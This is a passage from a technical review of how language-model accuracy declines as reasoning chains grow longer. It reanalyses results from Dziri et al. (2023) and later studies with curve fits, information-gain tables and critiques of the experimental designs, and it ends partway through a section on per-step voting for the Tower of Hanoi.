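The researchers used 40 problems at each of ten depths from 5 to 50 steps. With five models and three tasks, that makes 6,000 trials, all at temperature 0. The table gives the fitted values of p:

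| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.5 or less |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.5 or less |

On the alliances task, 1,953 of the 2,000 trials failed. The paper estimates Claude's 50% horizon there at 4.7 steps, but this is an extrapolation, because Claude solved only 35% of the problems at depth 5, the shallowest tested. The fitted curve predicts 48% at that depth because a few successes at depths of 25 and more raised p. The 35% alone would imply p = 0.81 and a horizon of 3.3 steps. A test that starts at one or two steps would show where Claude's accuracy crosses 50%.

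The researchers describe the collapse on this task as a ceiling that prompts don't usefully shift. Telling Claude to restate all relationships after every step left it at 0 out of 20 at depth 15. Labelling each person's position in the list raised its score to only 4 out of 20, but this suggests that some of the difficulty lies in keeping the list in order.

Chapra and colleagues also compared the models' written steps with the correct ones. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers came after at least one wrong step. For Claude, the share was 8% on the variables task and 56% on the alliances task, where it had only 25 correct answers. A score based on final answers can therefore overstate how well a model carries out the steps, especially on the hardest tasks.

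### Testing the fit

Chapra and colleagues report that p^N explains more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on the grid and variables tasks. Their own figures for Claude on the grid don't support this. The last two columns of this table are the recovery curve with the best-fitting values (e about 13%, c about 1.7%) and the Nth root of the observed accuracy:

| Depth | Observed | p^N with p = 0.929 | With recovery | Implied p |
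|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 69% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 25% | 48% | 29% | 0.87 |
| 15 | 15% | 33% | 19% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 8% | 23% | 14% | 0.88 |
| 25 | 20% | 16% | 13% | 0.94 |
| 30 | 10% | 11% | 12% | 0.93 |
| 35 | 15% | 8% | 11% | 0.95 |
| 40 | 8% | 5% | 11% | 0.94 |
| 45 | 15% | 4% | 11% | 0.96 |
| 50 | 10% | 3% | 11% | 0.96 |

The baseline's predictions are too high at every depth up to 20 and mostly too low after that. It explains about 25% of the variance in this row. A chi-squared test, which compares the gaps between predicted and measured accuracy with those expected by chance, gives about 50, while a correct formula would average about 9. On the variables task, the same test gives about 8 for Claude, so p^N fits Claude's results there well.

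The misfit also distorts the horizon. The confidence interval for p on the grid is 0.918 to 0.937, which gives horizons of 8 to 11 steps, but the observed accuracy crosses 50% at about 6 steps, between depths 5 and 10.

Chapra and colleagues expected a deviation in the other direction. They call p^N optimistic because an early error corrupts the steps that follow. But under this formula, one error already makes the answer wrong, so later errors can't lower the prediction further.

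The recovery curve, with a floor of about 11%, fits the row much better, but recovery is probably not the whole explanation. At those values of e and c, nearly half of Claude's correct answers would follow a wrong step, but the researchers found that 21% did. Lucky guesses can't account for the rest, since nine digits can fill the grid in 362,880 ways.

### Easy and hard problems in one curve

Another likely cause of a flat tail is that some problems are easier than others at the same depth. Suppose a model has p = 0.99 on half of the problems and p = 0.90 on the other half. Its accuracy is 63% at 10 steps and 31% at 50, so the implied p rises from 0.954 to 0.976. It rises because the model gets almost none of the harder problems right at 50 steps, so nearly all of its correct answers come from the easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote about software tasks, and Zhao proved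 that the curve alone can't rule it out, because many curves with an apparently falling error rate are also exact mixtures of curves with constant error rates.

Running every problem twice can separate the two explanations. If the model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, it succeeds in both runs of N steps with probability p^(2N), the same as in one run of 2N steps. This holds for each problem, so it also holds for the average. If the tail comes from a mixture, the share of problems solved twice at depth 10 should therefore equal the ordinary accuracy at depth 20. In the example both are 47%. If all the problems are equally hard and the tail comes from recovery, the share solved twice should be the square of the accuracy at depth 10, which is 39% in the example.

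The test only works with sampling, since two greedy runs would nearly always agree. It also assumes that the first ten steps of a 20-step problem are as hard as a 10-step problem, which wasn't true in Zhao's experiments. Zhao shows that if the final answers fit a model that makes this assumption, one can't tell from them alone whether the assumption fails. One can check it by asking for the intermediate result at a fixed step, such as step 10, and comparing its accuracy in short and long versions of the same problem.

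### Straight lines, cliffs and dips

In LongReasonArena, models carry out algorithms by hand. Ding and colleagues took programming exercises from LeetCode, generated inputs of different sizes, and asked for the program's output. They measured difficulty by the number of lines a reference program executes, from about a hundred to a million. Accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of that number, and the fitted line explained 91% to 98% of the variance for the four reasoning models they analysed. OpenAI's o1 scored 59.3% on the easiest level, 29.6% on the middle one and 16.4% on the hardest, a loss of roughly 20 points for each tenfold increase in lines executed.

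This is far from p^N. The median problem takes 1,444 lines on the easiest level and 31,592 on the middle level. If o1's 59.3% on the easiest level came from a constant error rate per line, its accuracy on the middle level would be about 0.001%.

One reason is that lines of code are a poor measure of how many steps the model takes. Ding and colleagues estimate that the hardest level takes at least a million tokens to work through, while most of their models had a limit of 32,000 tokens for reasoning, so any correct answer there must have come from a shortcut or a guess. The benchmark also mixes about 300 different exercises. If their horizons are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share that a model can still solve falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase in length, which produces a straight line. The token limit probably explains part of the decline too, since replies without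 a final answer count as wrong.

A good straight-line fit is weak evidence against an exponential. On one exercise, finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target, a straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of the list's length explained 97.5% of the variance. A straight line fitted to an exact exponential explains 97.6% when the exponential is measured at seven points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as it falls from 90% to 10%.

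Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy held steady over some ranges of difficulty and dropped abruptly in others, eventually to the chance rate. They call these drops "logical phase transitions". Their difficulty score is a weighted sum of logical symbols and reasoning steps, transformed to fit the data better. Transforming the horizontal axis changes how steep a curve looks, so a drop that is abrupt on this scale might be gradual on a plain count of steps. GPT-5.5's late drop on ProLong is similarly ambiguous because the number of rule applications grows much faster than the depth.

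Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as depth increases. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on logic problems dipped at depth 7 and fully recovered by depth 8. A test with only depths 5 and 10 would have missed the dip. GPT-4o and o3-mini stayed at 99% or more up to depth 10, and results like that give almost no information about the shape of the curve.

A straight line fitted to accuracy against depth itself is the least useful summary. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) fitted such lines for models trained on two versions of a dataset. On one version, some models fell to random guessing by depth 3 or 4, yet the average slope was slightly gentler than on the other (−3.0 points per step against −3.5) because accuracy stayed flat once it reached the chance rate.

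To choose between curves, a tester can fit each one by maximum likelihood and compare them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). It equals twice the number of free parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so a curve has to earn each extra parameter. Lower is better, and only the differences matter. For Claude's row on the grid, the approximate values are:

| Curve | Formula | Free parameters | AIC |
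|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | p^N | 1 | 380 |
| Recovery | f + (1 − f)b^N | 2 | 347 |
| Stretched exponential | exp(−(N/L)^k) | 2 | 354 |
| Straight line in log N | a − b log N | 2 | 356 |

The stretched exponential is useful because one number, k, describes the shape. The plain exponential has k = 1, a cliff has k above 1, and a long tail has k below 1. The best fit here has k of about 0.5. The plain exponential is clearly the worst of the four curves, but the other three are so close that 400 trials aren't enough to choose firmly between them. The choice matters most beyond the tested range. At 500 steps, the recovery curve predicts 11% and the stretched exponential almost nothing.

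### From per-step accuracy to a horizon

Sinha and colleagues define the horizon H_s as the first step at which the share of runs without any mistake falls below s. Under the assumptions of the p^N baseline, the earlier formula for the 50% horizon becomes, for any success rate s,

H_s = ln s / ln p,

rounded up to a whole step. For p = 0.99, the 80% horizon is 23 steps.

A small gain in p lengthens the horizon far more when p is already high. For s = 0.5 the horizon is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.905 adds less than half a step, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 69. Errors in measuring p also have a larger effect on the horizon when p is high. Claude's p on the variables task has a narrow confidence interval of 0.985 to 0.989, but the corresponding interval for its horizon is 46 to 63 steps.

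Sinha and colleagues' own experiments show where the assumptions fail. On their running-total task, models without written reasoning became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or deliberately wrong ones. Even with a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though the largest models stayed close to perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered it further, including for the largest models. Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

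Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed at its first mistake, so only the effect of a long but correct history shortens the horizon as they define it. Earlier mistakes lower the chance of recovery, c, which matters for tests that score only the final answer.

A horizon measured at a high success rate also depends on only a few failures. Sinha and colleagues estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2,176 steps by searching for the longest task with at least 80% accuracy, using 20 to 50 samples for frontier models. At 80% accuracy, samples that small give a margin of error of 11 to 18 percentage points. If the true accuracy at 2,176 steps were 65%, the p^N curve would put the 80% horizon at about 1,130 steps, roughly half the reported figure.

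## What Dziri et al. (2023) tested and found

Dziri et al. (2023) tested whether language models can solve problems by combining many simple steps. They prompted five models with three kinds of generated problems, then trained one of the models on small problems. The trained model did well on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones.

### The three tasks

The multiplication problems are questions such as "What is 4 times 32?", with one to five digits in each factor. There are 15 sizes, from 1 × 1 to 5 × 5 digits, if the order of the factors doesn't matter.

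The logic grid puzzles describe a row of houses and ask which attributes belong to each. In the paper's example, Peter, Eric and Arnold live in three houses, and each has a favourite sport and a car. There are six clues:

- The Ford owner loves tennis.
- Arnold lives in the third house.
- The Toyota owner lives directly to the left of the Ford owner.
- Eric owns the Toyota.
- Eric loves basketball.
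- The tennis fan and the soccer fan live next to each other.

Since the tennis and soccer fans are neighbours, the basketball fan must live at one end of the row. Arnold has the third house, so Eric has the first and Peter the second. Eric's Toyota is then in the first house, the Ford in the second and the Tesla in the third. Peter, who owns the Ford, loves tennis, which leaves soccer for Arnold.

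To make a puzzle, the generator draws a random solution, writes down many clues that are true of it, and deletes redundant clues at random as long as the solution stays unique. The puzzles have two to six houses and two to six attributes. To measure depth, the researchers ran a solver that always uses as few clues as possible to fill the next cell. The solver needs five steps for this example.

In the third task, the model gets a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and has to choose the ones with the largest sum, without choosing two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. A solver can work from right to left and record the best sum for each part of the list:

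| Part of the list | Best sum without its first number | Best sum with its first number | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 5, 2 | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 5, 2 | 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 | 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |

A second pass from left to right then picks the numbers that give the sum of 8. The model must write the answer as 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, where 1 means chosen and 2 means not chosen. If several choices have the same sum, the model must give the one that comes first in dictionary order, so each problem has a single correct answer. The lists have up to ten numbers.

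The smallest problems are fairly easy to guess. A puzzle with two houses and two attributes has only four possible solutions, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. One with three houses and three attributes has 216. A list of two numbers has three allowed choices (the first, the second or neither), so a random guess is right 33% of the time. That falls to 8% for a list of five, which has 13 allowed choices, and to 0.7% for a list of ten, which has 144.

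### Models and settings

The five models were GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA (13 billion parameters) and Google's FlanT5-XXL (11 billion). Dziri and colleagues ran the tests between January and May 2023, at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.7. They used two prompt formats, one with only questions and answers and one with scratchpads, and tried both zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

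Dziri et al. report 500 test problems per task for each model. Spread evenly over 15 sizes of multiplication, that would be about 33 per size, but some of the scores are 99% or 1%, which are only possible with at least 67 problems. The 500 may therefore refer to each size, in which case a score of 59% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

The puzzle scores are probably much less precise. ChatGPT's and GPT-3's scores are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten puzzles per size or heavy rounding. With one dimension of the puzzle fixed at two, ChatGPT scored 80%, 40%, 10%, 40% and 0% as the other grew from two to six. If each score comes from ten puzzles, the rise from 10% to 40% could easily be due to chance.

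### Results from prompting alone

With zero-shot prompts, GPT-4 got 59% of 3 × 3-digit multiplication problems right and 4% of 4 × 4-digit ones, while ChatGPT got 55% and 1%. Adding solved examples without written steps hardly changed these scores, with GPT-4 getting 56% and 3% and ChatGPT 58% and 1%.

The appendix of Dziri et al. (2023) gives scores for every size. The table lists the sizes in order of N, the number of digit products each one needs. The last column is the accuracy per digit product, p, that would produce GPT-4's score if the p^N baseline held.

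| Digits | Digit products | GPT-4, few-shot | ChatGPT, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | Implied p for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1 | 5 | 95% | 98% | 76% | 0.990 |
| 3 × 2 | 6 | 88% | 85% | 41% | 0.979 |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 76% | 51% | 28% | 0.966 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 56% | 55% | 9% | 0.938 |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 42% | 26% | 10% | 0.917 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 18% | 11% | 4% | 0.867 |
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0.838 |
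| 4 × 4 | 16 | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0.803 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

GPT-4's accuracy falls steadily, and faster than exponentially, as the number of digit products grows. The model may have run out of capacity to compute the answer internally, since it was prompted to answer without a scratchpad. The count of digit products omits the additions and carries that combine the rows, which also grow with problem size.

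The two open models did much worse. LLaMA got only 60% of one-digit products right, and FlanT5 fell from 96% on one-digit products to 5% on products of two two-digit numbers.

On the puzzles, ChatGPT scored above zero at only 7 of the 25 sizes and solved no puzzles when both dimensions were four or more. Few-shot examples made the results worse. At the smallest size, where guessing would score 25%, LLaMA scored 44% and FlanT5 41%.

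Examples without written steps helped little on the number-picking task. LLaMA and FlanT5 scored near zero at every list length, even two numbers, where random guessing gets a third right. They probably failed to follow the instructions or the answer format, so their scores don't measure how well they can compare sums.

Scratchpad examples helped more. Dziri et al. report that the scratchpads raised GPT-4's accuracy on 3-digit by 3-digit multiplication from 59% to 92%. GPT-4 improved at most problem sizes in all three tasks, but its accuracy still fell to near 0% on the largest problems.

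The scratchpad for 35 × 90 shows why the improvement might stop. It puts each digit product on its own line and joins the digits of each row, but adds the rows in a single line at the end. A 3 × 3 problem takes 13 steps (nine products, three joins and one sum), and a 5 × 5 problem takes 31. If all steps were equally hard, 92% accuracy on 3 × 3 problems would predict 82% on 5 × 5 problems. But the last step of a 5 × 5 problem is a sum of five long numbers with no written carries, so the scratchpad leaves out the working for the part whose difficulty grows most. Dziri and colleagues tried several versions, some more detailed than others, and this one worked best.

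### Training GPT-3 on the problems

The models might have failed because they had seen too few problems of these kinds, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training on new examples). In the first set of experiments, the examples contained only questions and answers:

| Task | Training problems | Sizes in training | Larger problems for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | Up to 4 × 2 and 3 × 3 digits | Other sizes up to 5 × 5 digits |
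| Picking numbers | about 142,000 | Lists of up to five numbers | Lists of six to ten numbers |
| Logic puzzles | about 41,000 | Up to four houses and four attributes | Larger puzzles |

For the multiplication and number-picking tasks, Dziri et al. generated every possible problem up to the largest training size and held out 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They sampled the puzzles because there are too many to list.

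The appendix swaps the last two counts, giving 142,000 puzzles and 41,000 lists. The main text is right. Each number in a list has 11 possible values, so the number of lists with one to five numbers is

11 + 11² + 11³ + 11⁴ + 11⁵ = 177,155,

and the 80% left for training is 141,724.

The fine-tuned GPT-3 was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, including multiplication of two 3-digit numbers, where it had scored 9% before fine-tuning. Its accuracy dropped sharply on larger problems in all three tasks.

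GPT-3's high scores within the trained sizes may overstate what it learned about multiplication. The 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers include both 123 × 456 and 456 × 123. In a random split, the reverse of a held-out pair has about an 80% chance of being in the training data, so the model could get some held-out products right by recalling the answer to the reversed pair. Keeping both orders of each pair on the same side of the split would prevent this.

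Dziri and colleagues then repeated the training with scratchpads. For multiplication, they trained one version of GPT-3 on problems up to 3 × 2 digits and another on problems with answers of up to five digits. For the number-picking task and the puzzles, the training sizes were about the same as before. GPT-3 again did almost perfectly within the trained sizes and failed on wider or deeper problems.

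On multiplication, the scratchpad version's answers had the right number of digits for 100% of 3 × 3 problems, but for 12% of 4 × 1 problems, 54% of 4 × 2 problems, and none of the 4 × 3 or 4 × 4 problems. If these figures come from the version trained up to 3 × 2, as seems likely, the 4 × 1 result is surprising, because a 4 × 1 problem takes four single-digit products and the model had trained on problems that take six. However, the four-digit factor was longer than any it had seen in training, and GPT-3 may simply have learned to write out rows for factors of up to three digits.

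A failure on longer numbers is therefore weak evidence that a model can't handle a longer chain of steps. A tester could include some problems with long factors in the training data, such as 5 × 1, and then test on 4 × 3, so that the number length is familiar and only the number of steps is new.

### Longer training and a tokenisation test

Some small networks memorise their training examples and learn a general rule only long after their accuracy on those examples has stopped improving, which researchers call grokking. To test for this, Dziri and colleagues kept training GPT-3 on multiplication questions and answers for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, compared with 14 passes in their main run. This cost about $50,000. A second run with scratchpads took 30,000 steps, or 40 passes, and cost about $40,000.

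Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems. This is fairly weak evidence that grokking can't happen, because the original demonstrations used small sets of problems and thousands of training passes. Dziri and colleagues leave open whether longer training would work, but consider it too inefficient to be useful.

Cost limited the training sizes. Dziri et al. (2023) estimated that fine-tuning on every multiplication up to 5 × 5 digits would take about 9.1 billion examples, costing $12 million without scratchpads and $700 million with them.

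Tokenisation might also have explained the failures, since GPT-3 doesn't process numbers one digit at a time. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI architecture, from scratch on about 90 million multiplications of up to 4 × 4 digits, with a separate token for each digit and symbol. The model still failed on 3 × 3-digit problems.

This result shows that single-digit tokens aren't enough to solve the problem, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 failed on larger sizes. GPT-2 XL failed on 3 × 3 problems even though they were within its training range, where the fine-tuned GPT-3 had been nearly perfect. Small problems were also rare in its training data. The complete set of multiplications up to 4 × 4 has about 90.9 million pairs, of which 89% are 4 × 4 and less than 1% are 3 × 3.

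Later work suggests that the training method contributes to failures on multiplication. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers all scored below 1% on 4-digit by 4-digit multiplication after standard training. The underlying study, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), found that a model did learn the task with implicit chain-of-thought training, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. So this general type of network can represent the calculation, even though ordinary training on questions and answers didn't produce a model that could do it.

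### What the design cannot separate

In these tasks, depth, width and the total number of steps mostly increase together with problem size. For picking numbers, Dziri and colleagues chose a solution method whose computation graph is the same for every list of a given length. Going from seven numbers to eight therefore always changes both depth and width, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of them makes the longer list harder.

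Dziri et al. (2023) also plot GPT-4's multiplication accuracy against average parallelism. The computation graph for long multiplication depends only on the number of digits in each factor, so each problem size has one value of average parallelism. The plot therefore shows the same scores by size on a different axis, and its downward trend is not independent evidence that width causes the drop in accuracy.

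The scores on one-digit multipliers come closest to isolating the effect of depth. From 1 × 1 to 5 × 1 digits, the depth grows from 3 layers to 11, while average parallelism barely changes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98% for ChatGPT (zero-shot), 95% for GPT-4 (few-shot) and 76% for GPT-3 (zero-shot), so this kind of extra depth had little effect on the two stronger models. Adding digits to the second factor lowered accuracy much more, but it adds rows, digit products and layers of addition all at once.

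Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on shallow graphs and tested it on deeper ones, then did the same with narrow and wider graphs. Accuracy fell in both cases. But a deeper multiplication usually has longer factors too, and the 4 × 1 result suggests that unfamiliar length alone can cause failure. A cleaner design would hold problem size fixed and vary one source of difficulty, as Bolton and colleagues did when they compared problems with few and many carries.

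The study also used a single sampling setting, which could have affected the scores in either direction. If a model gives the right digit a probability of 60% and a wrong digit 25%, a nucleus threshold of 0.7 keeps both, and the model picks the right one 71% of the time. It would then get an answer with three such digits right only 35% of the time, while greedy decoding would get it right every time. If the wrong digit were more likely, sampling would do better. Without a greedy run on the same problems, we can't tell how much of the decline came from sampling. The greedy run by Shojaee and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it used a later reasoning model on different tasks.

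The OpenAI models in the study are long out of date, and testers can no longer rerun them through OpenAI's public service. GPT-3's text-davinci-003 went offline on January 4, 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of March 26, 2026 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the only one available during the tests, and October 23, 2026 for the general GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo models. OpenAI has also closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, which makes the training experiments harder to repeat on its newer models. The LLaMA and FlanT5 results are easier to check because those models have downloadable weights, and Dziri and colleagues published their code and data.

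Newer models do far better on the sizes where GPT-4 scored zero. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 answered all ten 5 × 5-digit products correctly in all three runs, and DeepSeek-V3 got 28 of 30 answers right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, got only four of 30. The researchers note that this is out of line with its results on other tests. Ten problems are too few for a precise score, and even o1's perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

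The amount of reasoning a model does can matter as much as its generation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested the same models at different reasoning settings on multiplication and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model | Maximal reasoning | Minimal or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% |
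| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% |

GPT-5's two scores on the same task differ by 84 points. Dziri and colleagues' prompts without scratchpads are closer to the setting in the right-hand column, so a comparison between their GPT-4 scores and a newer model's should use a similar setting.

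## Does the fall in accuracy show pattern matching?

Dziri and colleagues offered two explanations for the collapse in accuracy they measured. The pattern-matching explanation is that a model recalls pieces of similar calculations from its training data and joins them together instead of working through the calculation. They call this "linearized subgraph matching", because a piece of a computation graph is a subgraph and the model writes the pieces out in a line. The accumulating-error explanation is that the model does carry out the steps, but each has a small chance of going wrong, so a long solution almost certainly contains a mistake.

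These explanations predict different curves. A pattern matcher should do well on problems that resemble its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones, however short they are. If a model makes random slips, its accuracy should be close to p^N, regardless of the size of the largest training problem. The fine-tuned GPT-3 behaved more like a pattern matcher. One version was trained on problems of up to 3 × 2 digits. If it solved 99% of those, a constant error rate would predict 98.5% accuracy on 3 × 3 problems, but its accuracy on them collapsed. GPT-4, which was prompted without fine-tuning, declined more gradually, so its results don't clearly support either explanation.

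### Relative information gain

A model can get part of an answer right without calculating the rest. To predict which parts, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about one digit of the answer that disappears on learning certain digits of the question. If H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after learning X, the gain is

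(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

It is 0 if X reveals nothing about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

For random factors, the last digit of a product has an uncertainty of 3.03 bits. Learning the last digit of one factor reduces this by 22% on average, to 2.36 bits. Learning both last digits removes the uncertainty. For example, a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 always ends in 3. The first digits of the factors don't always determine the first digit of the product. If two 2-digit factors start with 7 and 8, the product lies between 5,600 and 7,031, so it can start with 5, 6 or 7.

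These are the gains for two 5-digit factors, with a zero in front of any product that has only nine digits:

| Known digits | Digit of the product | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one factor | Last | 0.223 |
| Last digits of both factors | Last | 1.000 |
| Last digits of both factors | Second to last | 0.101 |
| First digit of one factor | First | 0.199 |
| First digits of both factors | First | 0.793 |
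| First digits of both factors | Second | 0.088 |

A model that relies on such shortcuts should get the outer digits right and the inner ones wrong. GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 did this even at problem sizes where they almost never got the whole product right. The measure also matched the results on the number-picking task, where the first number in the list gives 0.69 of the information about whether it belongs in the answer, and the models' decisions were most accurate for that number.

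This pattern alone doesn't show that the models used shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends on one digit product and no carries, so a model doing long multiplication with occasional slips would usually get it right. A slip in a low column seldom changes the first digit. The middle digits depend on the most digit products and carries, whether or not the model uses shortcuts.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* gives clearer evidence because it follows a network through its training. The network had two layers, trained on 4 × 4-digit problems, and wrote its answers starting from the last digit. It learned only the easy digits, quickly getting the last two and the first, and later the third from the end. It never learned the four in between. About 81% of its digits were right, but only about 1% of its products, and training it for more than four times as long did not change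 these results.

The researchers then gave a network of the same size an extra training target: at each digit of the answer, it also had to predict the column's running sum, which is the sum of the digit products in that column plus the carry. It reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. They also examined the network that had learned multiplication from written steps that were gradually removed. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products, and its second layer collected the products that each answer digit needed, so together the layers formed a computation graph. A transformer can therefore learn the calculation as well as the shortcuts, although these networks were tested only on new problems of the size they trained on.

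### Sub-calculations that were common in training

The main evidence for subgraph matching comes from counting how often pieces of a solution occurred in the training problems. Each piece consists of one value in the solution and everything that led to it. In 7 × 49, for example, the piece that ends in 34 also contains the digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, and the carry 6. In both multiplication and number picking, solutions with right final answers contained pieces that were considerably more common in training than those in solutions with wrong ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that pattern matching may be the cause.

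The comparison is flawed because wrong answers would contain rarer pieces even if the model never recalled anything. Dziri and colleagues counted the pieces in the solution that the model wrote, including its mistakes. The training data contain only correct calculations, so a piece with a mistake never matches them. If a model makes a mistake at the second of ten dependent steps, nine of the ten pieces have a frequency of zero.

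Pieces that are common in training may also be easier. A piece that uses few of the question's digits occurs in many training problems, because the other digits can be anything, and it gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. Dziri and colleagues compared pieces of equal depth, which removes part of this effect, but such pieces can still differ in width and in the number of carries.

A fairer count would use the correct solution of every test problem and compare problems of the same size with the same number of carries. A stronger test would change the training data. A tester could remove every problem in which 3 × 8 = 24 meets a carry of 5, as in 37 × 8, but keep 3 × 8 with other carries, and keep 4 × 6 = 24 with a carry of 5, as in 49 × 6. The model would then have seen each step but never this combination. If it solves 37 × 8 as reliably as similar problems, it is combining steps.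 With commercial models, whose training data are secret, the tester can invent an operation, define it with a random table in the prompt and chain it to different depths, so that no piece of the problem can be common in training.

### Wrong steps and right answers

Dziri and colleagues also classified the mistakes in written solutions. A value is fully correct if it and everything before it are right. Otherwise it can be one of three types of error. In 7 × 49, the correct step is 28 + 6 = 34:

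| Type of error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The inputs are right but the step is wrong | 28 + 6 = 35 |
| Propagation | The step is right but an input is wrong | 27 + 6 = 33, after 7 × 4 = 27 |
| Restoration | The step is wrong but the result is right | 27 + 6 = 34, after 7 × 4 = 27 |

A wrong step on wrong inputs that gives a wrong result fits none of these types.

For GPT-4 given scratchpad examples and GPT-3 trained on scratchpads, nearly all values in the first layers of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. Dziri and colleagues took this to mean that the models can do single steps but fail to plan and combine them.

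Random slips would produce the same result. In a chain of 20 steps with a 2% error rate per step, the last value is fully correct 67% of the time, a propagation error 31% of the time and a local error 1.4% of the time. A propagation error is a step the model carried out correctly on the numbers it had, so it counts as evidence that the model was combining steps. Accumulating errors explain this result better than pattern matching does.

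The right answers that followed wrong steps are harder to explain by slips. On 4 × 2-digit problems, a size that was not in the special training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised questions and answers from its original training on web text. But there are 810,000 such products, and GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen most of them. It had solved 28% of problems this size with no written steps and no special training, so it may have worked out many of the answers internally, without using the written steps.

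The 82.3% may also be too high, because the scoring treats any value that isn't in the reference solution as wrong, even if it comes from a valid step in a slightly different method. Dziri and colleagues don't report how many correct answers there were. Even so, the figure suggests that the written steps often didn't produce the answer. Chapra and colleagues found this in only 14.5% of correct answers. A tester who wants to estimate per-step accuracy therefore has to score the steps directly.

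### What the accumulating-error argument assumes

Dziri and colleagues support accumulating error with two proofs. One covers a task made of n separate parts, such as the rows of a long multiplication. Suppose each part is wrong with probability ε, the errors are independent, and the model combines the parts perfectly. Its accuracy is then less than

c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)^n,

where c is the highest chance that wrong parts still give the right answer. As n grows, this limit falls towards c, which is tiny for multiplication. The other proof covers a single step that the model repeats n times, and leads to the recovery curve used earlier for fitting.

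Both proofs are correct, but they don't depend on anything specific to transformers. Dziri and colleagues write that the proofs apply to "any high-performant estimator of reasoning tasks", which would include a person with pencil and paper. The proofs also don't determine the length at which accuracy collapses. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, accuracy would fall to 50% at about 69,000 steps.

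The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the error rate has a fixed lower limit and that the model rarely recovers from errors. Checking each step lowers the error rate. If a check catches nine out of ten errors and the model then gets the step right, the horizon becomes about ten times as long. Self-correction raises the chance of recovery, so accuracy levels off above zero. Dziri and colleagues argue that a model choosing one word after another has little ability to recover, but the models they tested mostly wrote a solution once and never returned to it. Later reasoning models often go back over their work, and in Sinha and colleagues' test, earlier mistakes did not affect the Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

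### A million steps with voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to reduce the error rate by voting on every step. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models that Apple researchers tested had failed at about eight disks, or 255 moves, when they wrote out the whole solution.

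Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to a language model for every move:

1. The prompt contains the solution method, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. A program discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. The program keeps asking until one reply has k more votes than any other, then goes on to the next move.

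Suppose a single reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. The winner of the vote is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If p is above one half, a larger lead makes errors rarer very quickly:

| Accuracy of one reply | Error rate per move with a lead of 3 | Chance of a perfect solution with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance |
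|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 3 |
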